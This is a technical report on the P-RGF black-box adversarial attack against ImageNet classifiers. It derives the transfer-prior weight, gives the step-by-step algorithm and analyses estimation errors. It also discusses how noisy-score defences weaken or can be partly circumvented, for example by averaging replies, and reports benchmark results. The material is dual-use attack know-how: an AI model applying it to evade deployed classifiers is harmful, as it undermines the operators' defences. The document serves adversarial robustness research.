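The optimal weight reflects the same tradeoff between variance and bias as in Guided ES. Biasing the search directions toward a moderately good v helps when q is small, because random error dominates, but hurts when q is large, because the queries themselves provide plenty of information about the gradient. A better v makes the bias less harmful at every q.

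For α = 0.01 and D = 268,203, the optimal weight is 1 for any q up to 13. It is about 0.073 at q = 20, 0.013 at q = 50, 0.0056 at q = 100 and 0.001 at q = 500. With a stronger surrogate, the optimal weight stays at 1 up to a larger q. At α = 0.05, mixing in random directions improves an estimate only if it uses at least 337 queries.

With a single query (q = 1), the right side of the linear equation is zero, but the left side is zero only if α² = 1/D, so there is generally no optimal λ in the interior. The two thresholds, 1/(D + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), also both equal 1/D. This is because, by Theorem 1, the quality at q = 1 is N, which is linear in λ and therefore highest at an endpoint. It is optimal to put all the weight on v if v is better than a random direction, and none if it is worse.

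Guided ES has two separate thresholds on α even for a single pair of evaluations, about 0.0019 and 0.0043 for an Inception-v3 image, because its Gaussian directions vary in length. This variation adds a term to the expected squared length of the estimate, which becomes proportional to N + 2M. In P-RGF it is proportional to N + (q − 1)M, which is the same expression when q = 3. Setting q = 3 in P-RGF's upper threshold gives α² = 5/(D + 4), the value that Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived for one surrogate gradient. P-RGF's upper threshold on α rises from 0.0043 with 3 directions to 0.0192 with 50.

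### A worked example with 50 queries

This example again uses Inception-v3, with D = 268,203 and q = 50. It is not in Cheng and colleagues' paper, and the figures that follow are this report's calculations from their formulas.

The thresholds on α² are 1/268,301 and 99/268,301, so the middle regime runs from α ≈ 0.0019 to α ≈ 0.0192. This corresponds to a narrow range of angles between the transfer gradient and the true gradient, from about 89.9 to 88.9 degrees. If the two are just 1.2 degrees from perpendicular, P-RGF follows the transfer gradient without querying any random directions.

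Suppose α = 0.01. The numerator of λ₁ is 0.9999 × (26.8301 − 1) ≈ 25.83, and the denominator is 2,682.03 − 719.59 − 1 ≈ 1,961.44, so λ* ≈ 0.0132. With this weight, N is about 5.00 × 10⁻⁶, M is about 1.74 × 10⁻⁸, and the quality is 0.000213. Uniform sampling achieves 0.000186, and v alone 0.0001. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, with qualities in millionths. Uniform sampling has a quality of 186 in every row.

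| α | λ* | Quality of P-RGF | Quality of v alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0091 | 191 | 25 |
| 0.010 | 0.0132 | 213 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 0.0248 | 265 | 225 |
| 0.018 | 0.0757 | 329 | 324 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

At α = 0.01, the improvement over uniform sampling is about 15%. Matching it with uniform sampling would take 57 directions, so the surrogate saves roughly seven queries per estimate, before subtracting the queries used to measure α. The advantage over the better of the two pure strategies peaks at only about a third, at α ≈ 0.0137, where the two are equally good. The large savings come from the third regime, in which the attacker queries no random directions.

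The weights in the table are surprisingly small for most of the range and then shoot up. A simple approximation shows why. When D is much larger than q and α is well above the lower threshold, the formula for λ₁ reduces to roughly

λ* ≈ 1 / (2q − α²D).

For a fairly weak surrogate, α²D is small compared with 2q, and λ* stays near 1/(2q), or 0.01 in this example. As α²D approaches 2q, the denominator goes to zero and λ* rises steeply, from below 0.08 at α = 0.018 to about 0.32 at α = 0.019 and 1 at α = 0.0192.

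Although small, a weight of 0.0132 is about 3,500 times the share that v would get under uniform sampling. At this weight, each sampled direction makes an angle of about 83 degrees with v. Increasing the weight to the Guided ES default of one half would lower the quality to 0.000105, which is worse than ignoring the surrogate and barely better than following v without any queries.

The slopes that the attacker measures explain this result. The slope along each sampled direction is

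u·g = √λ · α + √(1 − λ) · (r·g).

The first part is the same for all 50 directions, and only the second depends on the random vector r. At λ = 1/2, the first part is 0.0071 and the second is typically about 0.0014, so all 50 measurements are nearly equal and the attacker has in effect measured the slope along v 50 times. At λ = 0.0132, the first part is 0.0011 and the second is about 0.0019, so the attacker can still tell good random directions from bad ones by their slopes.

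Even at the best λ, the common part adds noise in directions perpendicular to v, because it multiplies every r in the estimate by an amount unrelated to whether r points uphill. This is one reason the quality at α = 0.01 is below 0.000286, the sum of the qualities of v and of 50 uniform directions. The weight λ* is optimal only for estimators of this form, so an estimator that keeps v and the random directions separate could do better. The projection estimator keeps them separate, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* also treats v differently from the random directions.

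### The complete algorithm

At each step of PGD, an attacker who uses P-RGF does the following:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1, which gives v.
2. Estimate α with a small number of queries to the target, and replace v by −v if the estimate is negative.
3. Calculate λ* from α, q and D.
4. If λ* = 1, return v as the gradient estimate and stop.
5. Otherwise draw q directions u = √λ*·v + √(1 − λ*)·r, measure the slope of the loss along each by a finite difference, and return the average of the directions weighted by their slopes.

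PGD then rescales the returned vector and moves the image along it.

Step 4 returns v because, at λ = 1, the random part of the sampling formula disappears and all q directions equal v. Querying them would produce the same slope q times, and the weighted average would be a multiple of v, which PGD would rescale to v. The attacker could learn only whether the loss rises along v or along −v, which is already known from estimating α. The sign of v matters only in this case, where no later measurement would correct it.

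In *attack.py*, the code that accompanies the paper, a step with q = 50 normally takes 52 queries: one for the loss at the current image, one for the slope along v and 50 for the sampled directions. A step that returns v skips the last 50, so it normally takes two. Some steps take more, because the program periodically makes another ten queries to update its estimate of the gradient's length.

The formula for λ* ignores this difference in the number of queries. It maximizes quality for a given q, as if the q queries had already been made. At α = 0.018, an attacker following the formula would use 50 queries to raise the quality from 324 to 329 millionths, an improvement of less than 2%. An attacker who wanted the most progress per query on that step would follow v instead.

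But if the attack always follows v, the surrogate's errors can accumulate from step to step, as described in the first section. A criterion based on one estimate at a time does not account for the tradeoff between this accumulated error and the queries saved. Switching at λ* = 1 is therefore a sensible way to save queries, but the theory does not show that it is the best threshold.

### Combining v with a smaller image space

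P-RGF can also exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their bandit attack. The attacker draws each random vector on a coarse grid of 50 × 50 pixels with three colours and enlarges it to full size by copying values, so the random directions lie in a subspace of d = 7,500 dimensions. Let A² be the fraction of the true gradient's squared length that lies in this subspace. The covariance becomes λvvᵀ + ((1 − λ)/d)P, where P is the projection onto the subspace, and the same optimisation gives thresholds on α² of A²/(d + 2q − 2) and A²(2q − 1)/d. Between them, λ* = A²(A² − α²(d + 2q − 2)) / (A⁴ + α⁴d² − 2A²α²(q + dq − 1)). The derivation treats v as perpendicular to the subspace, which is only approximately true. Cheng and colleagues describe how to estimate A² from queries, but *attack.py* sets it to 3.5 d/D, about 0.098, on the assumption that the subspace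 contains 3.5 times as much of the gradient's squared length as a random subspace of the same size would. On that assumption, 50 random directions without v have a quality of about 0.00065 instead of 0.00019. Because the random queries are more informative, v has to align better with the true gradient to replace them, and the middle regime shifts to values of α between about 0.0036 and 0.036. According to a comment in the code, the programmers corrected an error in the calculation of λ for this variant in September 2023, almost four years after the conference.

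## What happens when the estimated cosine similarity is wrong

The formula for λ* requires the cosine α, which depends on the target's true gradient. The attacker does not have that gradient, so P-RGF estimates α from a handful of queries. If the estimate is too high, the attack follows a poor surrogate, and if it is too low, the attack uses queries on random directions when the surrogate alone would have done better.

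### Measuring α with a few queries

By definition, α is the slope of the target's loss along the transfer gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient:

α = v·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

A finite difference along v estimates the numerator with one extra query. The denominator, the norm of the gradient, is harder to estimate, but it is a single number, so it takes far fewer queries than estimating all 268,203 entries of the gradient.

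To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues draw S random unit vectors w₁, …, w_S uniformly and measure the slope along each. By the symmetry argument of the first section, the squared slope (w·∇f)² averages ‖∇f‖²/D, whichever way the gradient points. Averaging the S squared slopes and multiplying by D gives

‖∇f(x)‖² ≈ (D/S) Σ_s ((f(x + σw_s) − f(x)) / σ)²,

and the square root of this is the estimated norm.

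Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the norm estimate every ten PGD steps, reasoning that the norm usually changes slowly. They measure the slope along v at every step. Estimating α therefore takes about two queries per step on average, which is a small share of the queries in a step that samples 50 directions but most of the queries in a step that simply returns v.

### The sampling error of the norm

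In high dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along the gradient is almost exactly normal with variance 1/D. The estimated squared norm, divided by the true one, is then the average of S squared standard normal variables, which has mean 1 and variance 2/S. Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the norm is roughly

½ √(2/S) = 1/√(2S),

or about 22% for S = 10.

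Cheng and colleagues also measured the error on Inception-v3 as the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true norms, relative to the true norm. They plotted it for S up to 50, on an axis marked from 0.1 to 0.6. The normal approximation predicts an error of 0.64 for S = 1 and 0.10 for S = 50, so random sampling seems to explain most of the error they measured. They considered the error at S = 10 acceptable.

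If the slope along v is exact, the norm is the only source of error in the estimated α. With S = 10, the estimate then lies between 0.70 and 1.75 times the true value in 95% of cases. For a surrogate with a true cosine similarity of α = 0.01, the estimate would usually fall between 0.007 and 0.0175.

The attacker could reduce this error without extra queries. In a step that samples 50 directions, the attacker can subtract the known contribution of v from each measured slope. This leaves 50 slopes along random directions, enough to estimate the norm to within about 10%. The program *attack.py* doesn't do this.

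The coarse-grid version of P-RGF also depends on A, which Cheng and colleagues propose to estimate by dividing the norm of the gradient's projection onto the grid's subspace by the norm of the whole gradient. With ten directions used to estimate each norm, each estimate has an error of 22%, which gives an error of about 32% in A.

### What a wrong value costs

The quality formula F(λ) from the previous section shows how much an error in the estimated α reduces quality. The attacker calculates λ* from the estimated α, but the resulting quality depends on the true α. This table gives calculated qualities, in millionths, for D = 268,203 and q = 50.

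| True α | Estimated α | Weight used | Quality obtained | Quality with the correct α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.017 | 212 | 213 |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 258 | 265 |
| 0.015 | 0.020 | 1 | 225 | 265 |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 1 | 25 | 191 |
| 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1,158 | 2,500 |
| 0.050 | near 0 | 0 | 186 | 2,500 |

Overestimating α by 25% lowers the quality in the first row by less than 1%, because F is nearly flat around its maximum. An error that crosses the upper threshold, α ≈ 0.0192, changes whether the method uses v alone. With ten random directions, a surrogate with a true cosine of 0.015 appears above the threshold about 19% of the time. This error lowers the quality by only 15%, because v alone is almost as good as the best mixture near the threshold, and it saves the attacker 50 queries.

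Ordinary sampling error appears to do little harm. When Cheng and colleagues gave the attack on Inception-v3 the true gradient norm, it succeeded on 98.1% of images with an average of 768 queries. With the estimated norm, it succeeded on the same percentage with an average of 745 queries.

A large overestimate is more serious. If the true α is 0.005 but the estimate is 0.02, the method returns v, with a quality of 0.000025, although the best mixture would have achieved 0.00019. The step still has higher quality per query, because it takes two queries instead of 52, but repeating the mistake can stall the attack. Suppose that v stays the same from step to step and the loss is linear. Under the ℓ2 budget of 16.4, eight steps of length 2 move the image almost to the edge of the allowed region, but only about 0.08 units along the true gradient. Further steps along v achieve almost nothing until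 v or the estimate changes.

A large underestimate wastes queries instead. If the true α is 0.05 but the estimate is close to zero, the method samples only directions perpendicular to v. It then gets a quality of 0.000186 from 52 queries, when two queries could have given 0.0025. The attack still makes progress, at about the same rate as plain RGF.

Sampling error alone almost never produces either mistake. The norm estimate would have to be four times too small to make a true cosine similarity of 0.005 look like 0.02, and with S = 10 this happens in about 2 of every 100,000 trials.

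### Attacks with a deliberately fixed weight

Fixing λ in advance shows what happens when an attack persistently gives the surrogate too much or too little weight. Cheng and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 50 directions per step and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. A NeurIPS reviewer had suggested 0.05 as a better comparison than 0.5. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack for three target classifiers.

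| Norm and weight | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, plain RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| ℓ2, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| ℓ2, λ = 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| ℓ2, λ* | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| ℓ∞, plain RGF | 94.4%, 1,565 | 98.8%, 1,064 | 99.4%, 990 |
| ℓ∞, λ = 0.5 | 85.4%, 1,578 | 92.2%, 1,180 | 95.1%, 1,046 |
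| ℓ∞, λ = 0.05 | 92.7%, 1,409 | 97.5%, 1,131 | 98.3%, 891 |
| ℓ∞, λ* | 93.8%, 979 | 98.5%, 635 | 99.0%, 507 |

A weight of 0.5 is far too large for most surrogates. As in the previous section's example, the attack in effect follows the surrogate gradient, with its sign corrected, but still spends queries on all 50 directions. In the ℓ∞ test on Inception-v3, it succeeded on 85.4% of images, nine percentage points below plain RGF. Plain RGF, which gives v too little weight, succeeded about as often as P-RGF with λ* but took 60% more queries. As the calculations suggested, too much weight on v mainly causes failures, while too little mainly increases the number of queries.

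The query averages make the weight of 0.5 look better than it is, because they leave out the images on which an attack failed. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of 2,808 for λ = 0.5, 2,037 for plain RGF, 2,036 for λ = 0.05 and 1,538 for λ* in the same test. By this measure, λ = 0.05 has no advantage over plain RGF, which ignores the surrogate. In the ℓ2 test, where none of the four attacks failed often, both fixed weights still average fewer queries than plain RGF.

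A coarse pixel grid makes random directions more informative and the large weight, λ = 0.5, even less useful. In the ℓ∞ test on Inception-v3 with the grid, λ = 0.5 succeeded on 91.2% of images and took an average of 1,403 queries. Uniform sampling succeeded on 97.2% with 1,034 queries, λ = 0.05 on 97.7% with 1,005, and λ* on 97.3% with 812. Under the ℓ2 norm, λ = 0.5 took 1,047 queries, compared with 910 for uniform sampling, 754 for λ = 0.05, and 649 for λ*.

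These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of calculating the right weight, because the adaptive attack also skips 50 queries whenever λ* = 1 and the fixed-weight attacks never do. Another experiment isolates the effect of the weight. Cheng and colleagues ran P-RGF against Inception-v3 and, along its path, also estimated the gradient with fixed values of λ. They measured the cosine similarity between each estimate and the true gradient. This measure does not depend on the number of queries. On average, λ* gave a higher cosine than any fixed value, even though they calculated λ* from the estimated α.

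### The surrogate becomes less useful during an attack

A single fixed weight also cannot suit every stage of an attack. In the same experiments on Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that the average cosine between the transfer gradient and the true gradient was highest at the beginning and fell as the attack went on. The average λ* fell with it. The cosine between P-RGF's own estimate and the true gradient fell less, because the method gradually relied less on the surrogate and more on the queries.

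The plotted cosines lie on an axis marked from 0.010 to 0.025, so the surrogate gradient's average cosine similarity in these attacks was close to the threshold of 0.0192. The axis for the average λ* is marked at 0.2 and 0.4, but hardly any individual image should have a weight in that range, because λ* rises steeply just below the threshold. An average of 0.3 most likely means that P-RGF returned v for about three images in ten and used a very small weight for most of the others.

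Part of the decline may come from a change in which images are being averaged. Attacks usually succeed early on images whose surrogate gradients are well aligned. If those images then drop out of the average, the average cosine falls even if α has not changed for any of the remaining images. Either way, attacks still running after many steps benefit less from the surrogate, and an estimate of α from the start would be too high for them.

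### Stale norms, curvature and rounded scores

P-RGF measures the slope along v at every step but divides it by a gradient norm that can be nine steps old. If the norm has doubled since the last measurement, the estimated α is twice the true value.

With the cross-entropy loss, the cosine can easily be overestimated early in an attack. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's raw output, or logit, is p − 1, where p is the classifier's confidence in that class. As p falls from 99% to 96%, the size of this derivative rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the rest of the network responds as before, the gradient norm also becomes four times as large, and an outdated norm estimate would make a surrogate with α = 0.005 appear to have a cosine of 0.02. *attack.py* makes an additional norm estimate at the fourth step because, according to a comment in the code, the norm may change fast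 in the early iterations. Any remaining overestimate does limited harm because it occurs when the surrogate is most useful.

Curvature affects the numerator because the finite difference measures the slope plus σκ/2, where κ is the curvature of the loss along v. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, σ was 0.0001·√D, or about 0.052 for Inception-v3. When α is 0.01, the slope along v is 1% of the gradient's length, so a curvature of about 0.39 times that length would double the estimate. That much curvature would change the slope along v by about three quarters of the gradient's length over a single PGD step of length 2. The attacker could cancel the curvature term by also querying x − σv, which would take one more query per step.

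Rounded scores can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose the target reports its confidences to four decimal places. A typical random direction has a slope of only 0.0019 times the gradient's length, so the measured loss may not change along any of the ten directions w, even if it changes along v. The estimated norm is then zero. To avoid dividing by zero, *attack.py* replaces the norm with a tiny constant, which makes α enormous, and the program follows v until the next norm estimate. If f(x) is next to a rounding boundary, some of the ten differences instead jump by a full rounding unit, which makes the norm too large and α too small.

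The program has some protection against rounding. If the measured difference along v is exactly zero, it doubles σ and queries again. If the gradient estimate from the sampled directions is exactly zero, it multiplies σ by five. At every second step after such an increase, it uses two random queries to check whether it can return to the original σ. But it doesn't recalculate the norm after doubling σ for v.

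A wrong sign does harm only when P-RGF returns v without sampling, which requires the estimated cosine similarity to have an absolute value above the upper threshold. The loss then falls along the returned direction, and this direction has quality zero as a gradient estimate.

### How noise in the scores hides a useful surrogate

Some defences deliberately randomise what the target returns. Suppose that every returned loss contains independent noise with mean zero and variance s². The measured slope along w is then

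w·∇f + (e₁ − e₀)/σ,

where e₁ is the noise in f(x + σw) and e₀ the noise in f(x). The difference of the two has variance 2s², so the squared slope is larger by 2s²/σ² on average. The norm estimate multiplies squared slopes by D, which gives an expected squared norm of

‖∇f‖² + 2Ds²/σ².

The noise always inflates the estimated gradient norm but adds no systematic error to the slope along v, so the estimated α tends to shrink by a factor of √(1 + 2Ds²/(σ²‖∇f‖²)).

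Very little noise is enough to halve the estimate. For σ = 0.0001·√D, the dimension cancels and the added term is 2 × 10⁸ s². The estimate is halved when this term equals 3‖∇f‖², or s ≈ 0.00012‖∇f‖. If the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance along the gradient, that is a noise standard deviation of 0.00012. With much stronger noise, all the measured slopes are practically random, and the estimated α of any surrogate is typically near 1/√D, or 0.0019, the value for a random direction.

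Noise that lowers the estimate of α also makes the sampled directions less informative, yet P-RGF responds to the lower estimate by relying on them more. With α = 0.01 and q = 50, noise that halves the estimate reduces the quality of uniform sampling from 186 to about 47 millionths. The quality of the transfer gradient v stays at 100 millionths because the attacker computes v without querying the target, so following v would be better than sampling uniformly. P-RGF instead estimates a cosine of about 0.005, gives v a weight of 0.009 and obtains a quality of about 57 millionths. Even with the correct α, it would give v too little weight on a noisy target, because the formula for λ* assumes exact slopes.

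The attacker has several ways to reduce the error:

- Increasing σ tenfold reduces the added term by a factor of 100, but makes the curvature error ten times as large. For some targets, *attack.py* starts with a σ ten times the usual value.
- Averaging k replies to each query divides the noise variance by k, but takes k times as many queries.
- Querying the same image twice gives two replies whose squared difference averages 2s². After several such pairs, the attacker could estimate the added term and subtract it from the squared norm. *attack.py* does not attempt this correction.

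Repeating a query also reveals whether the target adds noise. *Dashed Line Defense* describes this weakness in a randomised version of its own defence, which returns one of two loss values for any input. If the two are equally likely, an attacker needs three queries on average to see both. The paper therefore prefers a deterministic version.

### Tests against noisy and misleading targets

One of the defended targets in Cheng and colleagues' 2019 tests randomly changed each input before classifying it. Under the ℓ2 norm, plain RGF succeeded on 19.5% of images, compared with 60.4% for P-RGF, which used a smoothed transfer gradient for this test. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the rates were 12.6% and 41.7%. The surrogate's gradient evidently remained useful despite the randomness, which hurt the attack that relied only on random directions much more.

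Newer defences change the scores more drastically. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. This leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the defence does not reduce accuracy or protect against hard-label attacks. If there are only two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%, while a multiplier of 10 gives practically 100%. Differences this large between two replies to the same image hide the change that a small step σ produces. Other defences that the paper reviews add random noise to the input, the logits or the features inside the network, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

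Javeri and colleagues compared several of these defences in 2026, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. They did not test P-RGF. Of the attacks they tested, the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues is the most similar to P-RGF, because both estimate gradients from differences between scores. The table compares the bandit attack with Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that reduce the classifier's margin. Both attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm.

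| Defence | Success rate of the bandit attack | Success rate of Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Noise added to the input | 41.5% | 80.5% |
| Noise added to the logits | 47.7% | 64.1% |
| Random logit scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% |

All three defences weakened the bandit attack more than they weakened Square. This is consistent with the noise calculation, because the bandit attack uses the size of a small difference, while Square needs only the sign of a difference produced by a larger change to the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the bandit attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 11.6% with input noise, 12.5% with logit noise and 4.2% with random scaling. The effect also depends on the target. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, logit noise of the same strength reduced the bandit attack's ℓ∞ success rate only from 87.1% to 76.0% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, while random scaling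 reduced the success rate to 47.8%.

Averaging repeated replies recovers some of the information that the noise hides. When Javeri and colleagues had the Square attack average ten replies for each change it tried, it succeeded on 36.2% of images against a vision transformer protected by random logit scaling. The limit was still 1,000 queries per image, so the attack could try only about 100 changes on each.

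Averaging does not help against a deterministic defence, which gives the same misleading output every time. One such defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, adjusts the logits so that the loss appears to slope the wrong way. In its linear version, the apparent slope is opposite to the true one. Dashtbani and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat this version by stepping in the opposite direction. Until the attacker notices the reversal, P-RGF would measure a cosine of the wrong sign for a good surrogate, reverse v, and return −v if the cosine's magnitude were above the threshold.

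Javeri and colleagues' own defence, Gradient Confusion, changes the scores so that the gradient they imply points in a different direction from the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the two gradients ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, and many of the measured angles were near 50 degrees. At 50 degrees, even a perfect estimate of the implied gradient has a cosine of 0.64 with the true gradient, or a quality of 0.41. P-RGF would also measure α against the implied gradient. If the surrogate gradient is not aligned with the added error, a true α of 0.025 would appear as about 0.016, which is below the threshold. The method would then start sampling directions whose slopes the defence has distorted.

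## P-RGF and gradient averaging tested on ImageNet classifiers

P-RGF builds the transfer gradient v into every direction it samples, so all the measured slopes share a part that gives little information about the rest of the gradient. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this, called gradient averaging. The attacker samples uniform directions without using the surrogate, then adds v to the finished estimate. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on the same classifiers.

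### Adding v to the finished estimate

The RGF estimator averages many rough estimates of the gradient, one per direction. Cheng and colleagues reason that v is one more rough estimate and can join the average. The attacker computes an RGF estimate from q uniform directions, scales it to length 1 to get a vector w, and returns

ĝ = μv + (1 − μ)w,

with a weight μ between 0 and 1. They use uniform directions here because an estimate from P-RGF's biased directions could be too similar to v.

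The best μ depends on how good v and w are. Let β be the cosine of w with the true gradient g, and B = E[β] its average. Uniform sampling favours no direction perpendicular to g, so the sideways parts of w average to zero and E[w] = Bg. This gives the two quantities in the definition of quality:

g·E[ĝ] = μα + (1 − μ)B,

E‖ĝ‖² = μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2μ(1 − μ)αB.

For an image, αB is tiny, so the last term hardly matters. Without it, the quality is

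(μα + (1 − μ)B)² / (μ² + (1 − μ)²).

This fraction equals α² + B² times the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors in the plane, (μ, 1 − μ) and (α, B). It is largest when they are parallel, which requires μ/(1 − μ) = α/B, or

μ* ≈ α / (α + B).

Without the small term, each estimate gets a weight proportional to its cosine with the true gradient. Including the term gives the exact solution, μ* = α(1 − B²) / (α(1 − B²) + (1 − α²)B).

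The attacker can calculate B without knowing the gradient, since B depends only on q and D. Cheng and colleagues approximate it by the square root of the quality of uniform sampling, √(q/(D + q − 1)). For Inception-v3 and 50 directions, the approximation is 0.01365.

At the best weight, the quality is approximately α² + B², the sum of the qualities of v and w. P-RGF's quality is lower. The table compares the calculated qualities, in millionths, for D = 268,203 and q = 50.

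| α | μ* | Quality of P-RGF | Quality of gradient averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 191 | 211 |
| 0.010 | 0.42 | 213 | 286 |
| 0.015 | 0.52 | 265 | 411 |
| 0.018 | 0.57 | 329 | 510 |

One disadvantage of gradient averaging is that it always adds v, so the attacker must get the sign of v right at every step. With α = 0.01, adding v with the wrong sign lowers the quality from 286 to 26 millionths. P-RGF works equally well with v and −v as long as it samples directions.

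### When to skip the random directions

The weight μ* is always below 1, so an attacker following the formula alone would query q random directions at every step, however good v was. Cheng and colleagues therefore set a cut-off c. If μ* is at least c, the attacker returns v without making the q queries.

The 2019 paper gives the cut-off as 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41, while Dong and colleagues give √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59. In the Inception-v3 example, the lower cut-off would make the attacker follow v alone from α ≈ 0.0097, where v has only a third of the quality of the averaged estimate, while the higher one would delay this until α ≈ 0.0193, where v has two thirds of that quality. P-RGF stops sampling at α ≈ 0.0192, almost the same point as with the higher cut-off.

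The two papers report identical ℓ2 results for gradient averaging on ImageNet, so they probably describe the same runs. The two cut-offs add up to 1, as the weights on v and w do, so one paper may have given the weight on w by mistake. The higher cut-off matches P-RGF's threshold, which suggests that it is the intended one.

### Results on undefended classifiers

As in their fixed-weight tests, Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 surrogate, 50 directions per estimate and a limit of 10,000 queries. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value could change by up to 0.05, in steps of 0.005.

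The table gives the success rate under the ℓ2 norm and the mean number of queries over successful attacks. "Grid" marks versions that draw random directions on the coarse 50 × 50 pixel grid.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| AutoZOOM | 85.4%, 2,443 | 96.2%, 1,589 | 94.8%, 2,065 |
| Bandit attack | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
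| RGF | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Gradient averaging | 97.9%, 735 | 99.7%, 320 | 99.5%, 250 |
| RGF, grid | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF, grid | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |
| Gradient averaging, grid | 99.2%, 644 | 99.7%, 239 | 99.7%, 240 |

By using the surrogate, P-RGF needed 61% fewer queries than RGF on ResNet-50, 56% fewer on VGG-16 and 43% fewer on Inception-v3, with almost the same success rates. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, possibly because the surrogate belongs to the same family of architectures.

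In successful attacks on VGG-16, the bandit attack averaged 278 queries and P-RGF averaged 331, but the bandit attack failed on 5.1% of images, compared with 0.4% for P-RGF. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are 774 for the bandit attack and 370 for P-RGF.

The same correction removes most of the difference between P-RGF and gradient averaging. On ResNet-50, P-RGF averaged 304 queries and gradient averaging 299. On Inception-v3, P-RGF averaged 921 and gradient averaging 930. The medians Dong and colleagues report are just as close, at 132 for P-RGF and 134 for gradient averaging on ResNet-50, and 320 and 314 on Inception-v3. Under the ℓ∞ norm, gradient averaging had a clearer lead on VGG-16, taking 560 queries to P-RGF's 635, with both succeeding on 98.5% of images. On Inception-v3, P-RGF took 979 queries and gradient averaging 974.

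Plain RGF uses 51 queries per step, so its median of 510 queries on ResNet-50 is ten steps. P-RGF's median of 132 is enough for only two steps with 50 sampled directions. On a typical image, P-RGF must therefore have either succeeded after very few steps or followed v alone for most of them.

Dong and colleagues regard the slightly lower query counts of gradient averaging as consistent with its lower theoretical error. But the theory predicts a much larger advantage, up to about 55% higher quality near the threshold. So little of it appears in the results probably in part because both methods return v when the surrogate gradient is good and rely on random directions when it is very poor. Quality is also a squared cosine, so 55% higher quality means only about 25% more progress per step on a linear loss.

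Another likely reason is that gradient averaging relies more on v. At α = 0.01, about 35% of the squared length of its estimate lies along v, compared with about 16% for P-RGF, so persistent errors in v harm it more. If the loss were linear and v never changed, the cosine between the total displacement and the gradient could not exceed about 0.029 with gradient averaging, or 0.038 with P-RGF. The surrogate's gradient changes as the image moves, which weakens this effect, but it should still reduce the advantage of gradient averaging in long attacks.

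Fixing the weight in advance hurts gradient averaging less than it hurts P-RGF. At α = 0.01, μ = 0.5 has a quality of 280 millionths, close to the maximum of 286. Even if v is useless, μ = 0.5 keeps half the quality of uniform sampling. In the ℓ2 tests, it took 958 queries on Inception-v3 and 485 on ResNet-50, compared with 1,309 and 673 for RGF, without lowering the success rates. Since the fixed weight is nearly optimal for moderate values of α, much of the further improvement with μ* probably comes from skipping random directions when v is good.

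### Results on defended classifiers

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defended classifiers. They used smoothed transfer gradients because these work better against defended models. The first defence is the randomisation defence from the previous section. The second compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which removes fine detail. The third passes the image through a guided denoiser, a neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. The table gives success rates under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

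| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5% / 27.1% | 19.5% / 12.6% | 50.3% / 26.0% |
| P-RGF | 61.4% / 44.8% | 60.4% / 41.7% | 51.4% / 32.9% |
| Gradient averaging | 69.4% / 51.8% | 72.8% / 51.9% | 66.6% / 38.7% |
| RGF, grid | 70.4% / 53.4% | 54.9% / 42.4% | 83.7% / 73.3% |
| P-RGF, grid | 81.1% / 64.0% | 82.3% / 66.9% | 89.6% / 76.0% |
| Gradient averaging, grid | 80.6% / 64.0% | 77.4% / 58.3% | 87.2% / 77.6% |

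Without the grid, gradient averaging beat P-RGF on all three defences under both norms, usually by a wide margin. With the grid, it lost to P-RGF on the randomisation defence, 77.4% against 82.3% under the ℓ2 norm and 58.3% against 66.9% under the ℓ∞ norm. With 1,000 images per attack, the sampling error in these differences is about two percentage points, so the reversal is probably real. On the other two defences, the differences between the grid versions are too small to rank the methods.

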